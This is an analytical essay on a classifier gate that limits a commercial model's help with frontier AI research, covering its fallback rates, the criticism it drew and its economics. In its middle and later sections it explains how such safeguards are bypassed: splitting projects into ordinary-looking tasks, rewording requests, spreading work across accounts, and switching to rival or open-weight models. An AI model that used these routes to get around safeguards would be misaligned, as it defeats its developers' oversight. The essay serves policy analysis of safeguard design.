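According to the Fable page, Anthropic charges for requests that the AI research, biology or distillation gate blocks before the model has produced any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks". An attacker who sends thousands of variations to find what the gate lets through has to pay for each one, but customers also pay when the gate blocks a legitimate request by mistake. Anthropic does not charge for such blocks in its other categories. It says these three categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no figures.

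Anthropic also says on the Opus page that it is refining its safeguards using "account trust signals", which is a small step towards a rule based on who is asking. It has gone further for cybersecurity and biology, where organisations can verify their identity through dedicated programmes and get looser safeguards. Neither support page lists such a programme for frontier AI research. A safety group that keeps triggering the AI research safeguard can only report the mistake and hope that Anthropic adjusts the classifier.

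### Which models have the limit now

Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have the AI research gate but Opus 5 does not, probably because they are more capable. Anthropic rates Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research and development.

It is less clear whether Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has safeguards that limit help with AI research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but none for AI research. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, names the same two areas and recommends the model for machine-learning research loops, in which it removes parts of a system to see what each contributes and keeps the changes that raise the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in having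 looser safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity", so the safeguards may also differ in other areas.

The limit probably still applies to Fable 5.2. The omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it, because the launch post for Fable 5 left it out too. It would also be odd to restrict Opus 5.5 but not the stronger Fable 5.2. Anthropic should say whether the limit applies, since a customer choosing a model for machine-learning work can't tell from the product page.

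If the gate does apply, the product page suggests that Anthropic means it to be narrow. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for removing parts of a model and measuring the effect, which is routine work at a frontier developer.

The unrestricted Opus 5 also makes the limit on the original Fable 5 less important than it was in June. Anthropic was already selling Opus 5 by early August, within about two months of restricting Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult command-line work, against 42.0% for Fable 5. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of very long engineering and research projects, Opus 5 scored 0.52 out of 1 and Fable 5 scored 0.48.

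Fable 5 had a clear lead over Opus 5 at the end of the long optimizer speedrun, although the two were close after one day. If each new Opus model replaces the last as the unrestricted option, a limit like this mostly delays access to an ability by a few months.

### How well Fable codes with the gates on

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the difference between their scores shows how much Fable's gates lower performance. For most coding tests, Anthropic publishes a single score for the pair, such as 81.2% for version 5.1 on SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects. An exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

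The test has 66 tasks, so a gap of 5.1 points equals three to four tasks. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. Chance could explain it, but the gates probably had some effect. The tasks include both computational biology and GPU performance work, and Anthropic does not say which gate stopped which task, so the whole loss could have come from the biology tasks.

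A newer comparison shows almost no loss. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, according to Anthropic's product page. The difference is about half a task, far too small to distinguish from chance.

Fable 5.1 also performs well on projects that involve some machine learning. One project in FrontierSWE v2 is to port a physics program to another language, and another is to train a language model to play a puzzle game. With its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57, the highest of the models tested at the time, and led on 22 of the 33 tasks that every model completed with a score. Anthropic found no major area of weakness. It does not report the score on the puzzle-game project, but Fable 5.1 could not have led on so many tasks if its gates had often interrupted ordinary engineering.

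These results support Anthropic's claim that the limit does not affect general coding. They provide much less evidence about the physicists or the hospital, because machine-learning work is only a small part of each test, so a gate could block much of it without changing the total by more than a few points.

### Which gates caused the fallbacks

Independent testers found that Fable 5's gates triggered often, but mostly for reasons other than AI research. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects several results from before Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model in June. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* adds a figure for FrontierBench.

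| Test of Fable 5 | Share of tasks flagged | Reported subject of the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | Mostly science |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Not stated |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Cybersecurity or biology |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity |
| FrontierBench | 42% | Not stated |
| ProgramBench | 100% | Not stated |

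None of these testers published a separate rate for AI research flags, so there is no independent figure to compare with Anthropic's 0.03%. Interconnects quoted Anthropic's statement at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. The AI research limit was still hidden then and caused no fallbacks, so the other gates caused those in the remaining sessions, which were under 5% of the total. A share of sessions isn't directly comparable with a share of traffic, but the AI research limit was probably a small part of the total disruption.

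ProgramBench, a programming test, is the most worrying result for general coding because Fable 5 answered none of it without a fallback. The cybersecurity gate is a more likely cause than the AI research gate, since few programming tasks involve training large language models. But AI research overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, as security does, so a broad AI research gate could also cause fallbacks on ordinary coding tasks.

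A customer doing general office work would hardly notice the gates, but a scientist could lose the model for much of the day. Vals AI calculated its overall index twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so at least 37.6% of those questions must have triggered a gate.

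The anonymous test on the website seconds0 adds little evidence, because it covers only one day in June and Anthropic has changed the classifiers since.

High fallback rates are partly a choice. Mowshowitz notes that on FrontierBench the rate fell from 42% for Fable 5 to 5% for Opus 5, while the classifiers on OpenAI's Sol never triggered. Measured resistance to attack changed little between the two Claude models, so Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic couldn't apply the same improvement to Fable.

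### Complaints from researchers and programmers

Technical AI safety researchers complained that the original policy withheld the best model from their field and did so secretly. The LessWrong poster asked friends who worked on safety whether their projects would trigger the limit. Almost none could tell, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Their work included training models to be safer and studying models' internal workings, and such work often involves the same code as frontier development. The limit affected 0.03% of traffic, but uncertainty about what would trigger it could discourage many more people from using the model.

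The post also pointed out that secrecy would stop the limit from improving. Users can report a visible gate's mistakes, which helps Anthropic correct the classifier, but they can't report mistakes they don't know about. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden limit over time without outsiders noticing.

After the reversal, one commenter on the post described asking Fable 5 to check and correct doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and the request fell back to Opus 4.8. The AI research gate seems to have flagged the request by mistake, though the comment doesn't name the gate. The commenter thought the work was still of high quality and would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

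Another commenter asked for help building a tool to classify bugs in a project of 200,000 lines, and the cybersecurity gate sent the request to Opus, which didn't recognise the technique the user had named. In a new conversation, Fable answered the same question and found many bugs. In this case the fallback did give an ordinary programmer less useful help, although the gate was again not the one for AI research. The different outcomes also show how much a gate's decision can depend on wording and context.

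Two comments are only anecdotal evidence. Most complaints in the press came from AI researchers and policy experts, although the later wording about kernels is most likely to affect GPU programmers. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

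### What Lambert, Ball and Howard objected to

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Anthropic was within its rights to use classifiers that notified users when triggered. He objected to the hidden limit because it misled customers and treated AI research differently from every other restricted subject. He asked why frontier AI research, if it was a real safety concern, didn't have a classifier like the others. Anthropic introduced one within two days. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had lost.

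Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argued that the policy gave strong support to people who believe that companies exaggerate AI dangers to justify monopolies. Making the gate visible does not answer this criticism. Anthropic defends the limit as a precaution against developers with weaker safeguards, but the gate makes no exception for competitors with good ones. A rule aimed only at danger would give careful competitors some way to qualify for an exemption.

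Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the limit on safety grounds. He argued that Anthropic, already the leading laboratory, was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while weakening that model for everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. His argument has grown stronger since June. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate also strengthens Anthropic's case that its models could help a careless developer, so it doesn't settle who should have the unrestricted model.

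Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers who need help with the AI part of a project on cancer or Alzheimer's. As written, the category shouldn't cover these projects, because they rarely involve training frontier language models. But in June the biology gate would probably have blocked many of them anyway.

Anthropic apologized only for the secrecy. It kept this category of refusal, which Willison would have preferred it to drop entirely. In the revised System Card, Anthropic says the gate should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, but it no longer gives an estimate of traffic. Anthropic also promises to make the detection more precise, which reasonably addresses concerns about mistaken flags. But Ball and Howard would object even if the classifier never made a mistake.

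### How far Anthropic could refine the biology gate

The biology gate is the best example of how much a developer can improve a boundary once customers can see it. On 7 August, only about two months after launch, Anthropic announced an update that cut the gate's fallbacks by about 85%.

The new rules described in detail harmless uses such as interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course. Anthropic checked that dangerous requests would still generally trigger the retrained classifier. The company argues that the broad first version was worthwhile because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

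Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the update helped patients, students and doctors much more than professional biologists, because the gate still blocked dual-use work. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Better rules can separate questions about symptoms from questions about toxins, but they can't distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner when both need the same experiment.

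An AI research gate could probably improve in the same way, up to a point. Anthropic could add rules that allow textbook questions, small models, existing libraries and the analysis of published papers, which might have kept the gate from flagging the commenter with the machine-learning paper. In the earlier example of a gate that flagged 95 restricted requests and 1,000 legitimate ones, removing 85% of the mistakes would leave 150 and raise the share of correct flags from 9% to 39%. This estimate is optimistic, because not all of the fallbacks that the biology update removed were mistakes.

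Professional users would remain the main difficulty for an AI research gate. In biology, most of the people who benefited from the update were asking everyday questions. Few people ask everyday questions about distributed training, and those who do are mostly engineers and researchers, so a larger share of legitimate users would be in the drug developer's position. Anthropic addresses this in biology by verifying organisations and giving them a version with looser safeguards. An AI research gate would need something similar to give the safety group and the hospital reliable access.

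### What other developers do

It is hard to establish whether OpenAI, Google or another developer restricts the AI research help it gives outside customers. Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters to be "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other frontier model, even after the change in June, but that judgement concerns the filters as a whole. Neither Understanding AI nor Goldman mentions a comparable limit on AI research at another company. The FrontierBench result suggests that OpenAI's Sol interrupts users less often, but a model that rarely interrupts users can still have a hidden limit.

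Silence from other companies is weak evidence that they have no similar limits. Critics learned of Fable 5's limit from Anthropic's System Card, not by catching the model giving weak answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post remarked that a company could easily do the same thing without disclosing it, while another thought the damage would be far worse if an employee then revealed it. The first commenter also guessed that Anthropic had disclosed the policy partly to encourage OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt something similar, but no public evidence supports this.

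By 2023 OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, much as Anthropic's terms do. Such a clause gives a company grounds to close an account or sue, but it doesn't stop the model from answering. The Fable limit was new because Anthropic tried to enforce this kind of rule request by request.

### What Anthropic's figures can't show

The number of requests Anthropic's gate flags doesn't show how many restricted requests it misses. If flags fell from 300 to 100 per million requests, the cause could be that frontier developers had stopped asking, found wordings that pass the gate or moved to another provider, or that Anthropic had narrowed the classifier.

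Anthropic has the data to check a random sample of the requests that passed, but it has not published such a study. By default, it keeps Fable prompts and answers for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some Fable 5.2 customers are exempt.

It is even harder to find out whether the limit has slowed any competitor. OpenAI and Google have their own strong models, and smaller developers can use those or an Opus model. Anthropic's product page lists Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project would accept a model's changes to its code. It lists Opus 5.5 at 45.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. A developer that lost access to Fable 5.2 could therefore switch to a model that is only somewhat weaker at coding. The alternatives were close in June too. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and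 GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%.

Competitors rarely publish how fast their research is going, and many other things affect it, such as new processors and new staff, so a slowdown after June might have an unrelated cause. A randomised trial could measure the effect on individual tasks. Anthropic could give half of a group of engineers Fable with the AI research gate on and the other half the same model with only that gate off, then compare how quickly they finished a set of training and debugging projects. The trial would show how much the gate slows someone who works openly, but not how much it slows a competitor trying to get around it.

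## Models of research work: what remains when a project is split into ordinary tasks

Suppose the company trying to build the world's best language model wants to test a new optimizer. An engineer writes a function for the new update rule, adds a setting to a configuration file, fixes a job that has stalled on the last batch, and writes a script that restarts failed runs and plots the results. A colleague then checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The hospital and the physicists ask models for help with nearly all of these tasks. Nobody at the company is hiding anything by splitting the project this way, since people often give models one task at a time.

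The composition argument against gates is that a frontier research project can consist mostly of tasks that are harmless and common by themselves, so a gate that checks each request separately will let most of the project through. Better classifiers don't solve this problem, because the requests that pass are correctly classified as ordinary.

### The limit on judging single requests

A short calculation shows how much such a gate could catch at best. Sort all requests into kinds, and suppose that no kind is more than k times as common in the frontier project as in legitimate traffic. Then, whichever kinds the gate flags,

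detection rate ≤ k × false positive rate.

If k is 20 and the gate wrongly flags 0.02% of legitimate requests, it can catch at most 0.4% of the project's requests. To catch half at the same false positive rate, the gate would have to flag requests that are 2,500 times as common in the project as elsewhere. A configuration file for ten thousand processors may be that distinctive, but such files make up a small part of the work.

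The limit applies to any judge that has only the text of one request, even an expert who understands the code perfectly. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. That matters less here, because people write ordinary code to be readable, and the gate lacks information about the customer's purpose.

### What splitting leaves to the user

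Defenders of gates can reply that a research project takes more than completing its separate tasks. Somebody has to decide which optimizer is worth trying, divide up the work, explain each piece, fit the results together and notice when the idea has failed. If the strongest model's main contribution is to do all that, a user who gets help only with separate pieces loses most of that benefit. Pieces small enough to look ordinary may also be easy enough for an older model, in which case the user gains little from having the strongest one.

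The evidence on how much models contribute to planning is mixed. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. On that evidence, a frontier developer that does its own planning and delegates the individual tasks to a model gives up very little. TasteVal points the other way, since by October Opus 5.5 was choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts, at least on problems with clear scores. A developer that does its own planning therefore gives up more as models improve, and a company with few good researchers already gives up more than one with many.

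Splitting also takes time. Suppose a project would take H hours without AI, the model makes the work a times as fast, and the user divides it into n pieces that each take c hours to explain, check and fit back in. The overall speed-up is

H / (H/a + n × c).

For a 100-hour project in 50 pieces, with a fivefold speed-up on the work itself, the result depends heavily on c.

| Time spent on each piece | Overall speed-up |
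|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| 6 minutes | 4.0 |
| 15 minutes | 3.1 |
| 1 hour | 1.4 |

Nobody appears to have measured c for frontier research. It may be low at a large developer, which already divides its projects among many engineers and has well-organised code. But the loss from splitting grows with the length of task a model can handle alone. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in April 2026, could work for at least 16 hours. Such a model would need only about six handovers for the 100-hour project. Even if each took an hour, the speed-up would be 3.8, compared with 1.4 if the project were split into 50 pieces. A gate that could force users into short tasks would therefore take away more from them every year, but it cannot do this while long ordinary programming projects are still allowed.

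### How much time a gate takes back

Now suppose that the gate does recognise part of the work. Let f be the share of a project that is recognisably AI research, measured in the hours it would take without AI, and let r be the fraction of that share that the gate actually recognises. The full model makes unflagged work a times as fast, and whatever help remains makes flagged work s times as fast. Then

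overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − r × f)/a + (r × f)/s].

If the full model would cut a 100-hour project to 20 hours, a is 5. With f at 30%, 30 of the 100 hours are AI research. If the gate flags all 30 and a weaker model still doubles the speed there, that part takes 15 hours and the other 70 take 14. The total is 29 hours, a speed-up of about 3.4. If the user gets no help with the flagged part, the total is 44 hours and the speed-up about 2.3. If the gate flags only half of the AI research and the weaker model handles that half, the total is 24.5 hours and the speed-up about 4.1.

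| Share that is recognisably AI research | Weaker model handles all of it | No help with any of it | Gate recognises half, weaker model handles that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

If only 10% of the work is recognisable as AI research, even a perfect gate with no fallback leaves the researchers working 3.6 times as fast as they would without AI. If 70% is recognisable, the gate removes nearly all the benefit of using AI.

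The restricted part becomes more of a bottleneck as models get better at everything else, an effect known as Amdahl's law. If the full model made work ten times as fast instead of five, the overall speed-up in the 30% case with a weaker model would be 4.5, a loss of more than half. However good the full model became at unflagged work, the overall speed-up could never exceed s/(r × f), or about 6.7 in this case. This is the best argument for a narrow gate, because a gate that seems mild now could matter a great deal later. But the ceiling doubles to 13.3 if the gate recognises only half of the AI research.

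The formula also assumes that researchers do every kind of work in fixed proportions. In practice they can do more of the work that AI speeds up, such as running many small trials in place of careful planning. Kwa (2026) argues that this substitution is already happening at Anthropic, though this is a METR researcher's personal view and some colleagues dispute it. The amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produced rose eightfold, whereas faster coding could at most have doubled it if coding used to take half of their time and the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck.

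Kwa's model covers the whole range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. At the midpoint that economists call Cobb-Douglas, the fivefold example becomes

5^0.7 × 2^0.3 ≈ 3.8

instead of 3.4, and withdrawing all help with the flagged part leaves 3.1 instead of 2.3. The gate does less in both cases. Kwa's evidence is about coding and everything else, though, and researchers may find it harder to substitute ordinary work for the recognisably frontier part.

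### Is fivefold realistic?

The most detailed outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent over eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that speed had doubled on well-specified tasks, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3.

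The published part of the case rests mainly on a benchmark index that rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR also relied on the evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more in three steps:

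1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
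3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so after several months of faster progress the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times.

Cotra stresses that the last figure is very uncertain. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff in informal Slack polls put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

There is good reason to distrust such self-reports. In March, the median answer in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was a fourfold increase in output, according to gentic.news. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, read literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy with staff who had no AI but did four hours of work every hour, which it considers very unlikely. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) found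 that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its size and framing. Experiments have problems too. Many software developers now refuse to take part in studies that would have them do some tasks without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low (METR, 2026).

Kwa estimates the speed-up from the amount of code produced rather than from self-reports. If coding took half of researchers' time and code output rose eightfold, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and because people now produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate dates from July and covers only help with coding.

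A fivefold speed-up therefore lies between a cautious estimate for the spring and a bold one for the autumn, both for a company that uses its own unreleased models. Outside customers probably gain less. Their work might be 2.5 times as fast with the full model and twice as fast with a weaker one. In that case, a gate that detects 30% of the work and sends it to the weaker model would reduce the overall speed-up from 2.5 to 2.3, and customers might not notice the difference.

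### How much of the work is recognisable?

The share f is harder to estimate than the speed-up. Owen's interviews suggest that coding and debugging take up much of a researcher's time. Kwa's figure of one half for coding is roughly the median of the estimates people considered reasonable when asked. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. If they skipped those experiments because of the time needed to write the code, a gate that doesn't restrict ordinary programming also preserves the gain from running them.

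Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public indicators, including the share of AI research that AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method and results for this indicator. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude studied how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how much of it AI did. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

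These figures depend on Claude's assessment of its own contribution. They also don't measure f, because Claude could lead a task that any software company might need, or merely assist with one that only a frontier developer has. But f could be estimated from the 378 categories. Reviewers who don't know the tasks' source could read samples from each category and judge whether a hospital or a bank might plausibly send the same request. The categories that fail this test, weighted by the hours they take, would give a reasonable value of f. Anthropic could publish that number without revealing the tasks.

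Whatever f turns out to be, a gate slows research progress less than it slows researchers. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With computing power unchanged, researchers who work five times as fast make progress 2.4 times as fast. In the 30% example, the gate with a weaker model as fallback reduces the speedup in their work from 5 to 3.4 and the speedup in progress from 2.4 to 2.0. The project takes 45% longer, but progress slows by only about 18%. If the model gave no help at all with the flagged part, progress would still be about 1.6 times as fast as without AI.

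### Judging accounts instead of requests

The limit on single requests doesn't apply to a series of them, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose 40% of a frontier team's requests are about distributed training, compared with 30% of the physics group's and 2% of an ordinary software firm's. If requests were independent, about eight would typically make the frontier team 1,000 times as likely a source as the software firm. Distinguishing the frontier team from the physics group with the same confidence would take about 300.

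Related requests tend to come together, so the real numbers would be higher, but a provider could still easily collect enough requests from a busy account. The harder problem is that a long record mainly shows what kind of work a customer does. A reviewer could quickly use it to identify machine-learning teams, but a frontier developer and a university group that trains language models might have nearly the same mixture of requests. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need signs of scale and purpose, such as model sizes that grow over several months or repeated comparisons with the best commercial models.

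Gathering those signs requires keeping more data for longer. Anthropic keeps Fable prompts for 30 days by default, which covers only part of a typical research project. If it kept them for a year, it would also hold a year of the hospital's code, possibly including patient details. Some of the customers under review would be Anthropic's competitors, and anyone who read their records closely enough to judge the project would learn their research plans.

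Providers can study usage without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions from some 235,000 people this way. The method works for usage statistics, but restricting a customer requires identifying a specific account, and a fair process would let somebody examine the evidence.

According to IT之家, when Anthropic monitors its own AI agents after the fact, the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. Reviews of customer accounts would probably also leave nearly all the decisions to models, because people could check only a tiny part of the activity. If the evidence were really independent, mistakes would be rarer than with single requests, but each would do more harm. A wrongly flagged request may delay the hospital's programmers by a few minutes, while a wrongly flagged account could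 leave them without the model for weeks. The hospital would need to know why its account was flagged and have a way to appeal.

Accounts also don't correspond one to one with projects. One company account may cover both payroll software and pretraining, and a large project may involve contractors and several model providers, so that no single provider has the whole record. Reviewing accounts would catch a frontier developer that did all its work openly in one place, but it would be much less effective if the work was spread out, whether or not the developer meant to hide it.

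### Verified access for known users

A provider can avoid much of this surveillance by asking customers who they are. The safety group could describe its project, name the people responsible and agree to an audit. The provider would then turn off the AI research gate for the group's account. Anthropic already does something similar for biology and cybersecurity.

This would improve the gate for everyone else too. In the earlier example, a gate correctly flagged 95 requests in a million and wrongly flagged about 1,000. If nine-tenths of the wrong flags came from customers who had since been verified, about 100 would remain, and the share of flags that were correct would rise from 9% to 49%. The provider could also broaden the gate, because most of the legitimate users it would otherwise block could bypass it.

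Verification favours organisations that have lawyers and an official address. A student or an independent safety researcher may have neither, and the hospital may decide that one fine-tuning job isn't worth the paperwork. The provider also has to trust verified users not to pass the help on, though it could limit the damage by granting access for a named project and a fixed period.

A competitor with good safeguards should be able to qualify too, but Anthropic would profit from finding a rival's safeguards inadequate. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data. The same evaluators could inspect a competitor that applied for access and report only whether its safeguards met a published standard. That would answer part of Dean Ball's objection about monopoly, provided the AI companies didn't write the standard alone.

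### The next best model

The calculations so far assume that the provider chooses s. But a customer can take the flagged part of the work to another company's model, so s can't be lower than the speed-up from the best available alternative. One company's limit therefore removes only the extra speed-up its model gives over that alternative.

Suppose a model makes AI research five times as fast where it isn't restricted, and a rival's model makes it four times as fast. In the 30% example, a customer who uses the rival's model for the flagged part still works 4.7 times as fast as without AI, about 7% slower than without the restriction. METR's trial with a fine-tuning script suggests a larger gap between models: participants with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those with the older Opus 4.6. If the next best model were that far behind, the customer's overall speed-up would be 4.0. It would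 fall to 3.4, as in the original example, only if every available model were weak or restricted.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make that unlikely. In the optimizer speedrun, Kimi K3 got further than Opus 4.8, the first fallback for Fable 5, although the conditions differed. Its Chinese maker, Moonshot AI, has released the weights of earlier Kimi models. If a freely available model is at least as good as the fallback, it sets the lower limit on s, and weakening the fallback further would achieve nothing. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model on their own research code.

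The largest competitors depend even less on other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Such a company might lose nothing if a rival restricted its public model. The restriction most affects developers who are skilled enough to use the best model for frontier research but have no comparable model of their own. These include start-ups and academic groups as well as any careless developers.

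A limit adopted by only one company has the same weakness that Anthropic sees in a unilateral pause. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would pause only if rivals at or near the frontier also paused in a way others could verify. A limit could still gain time while one model was far ahead of the rest, as Fable 5 may briefly have been on long research tasks. To achieve more than that, the leading developers would have to restrict roughly the same work at roughly the same time and find some way to handle models whose weights are already public.
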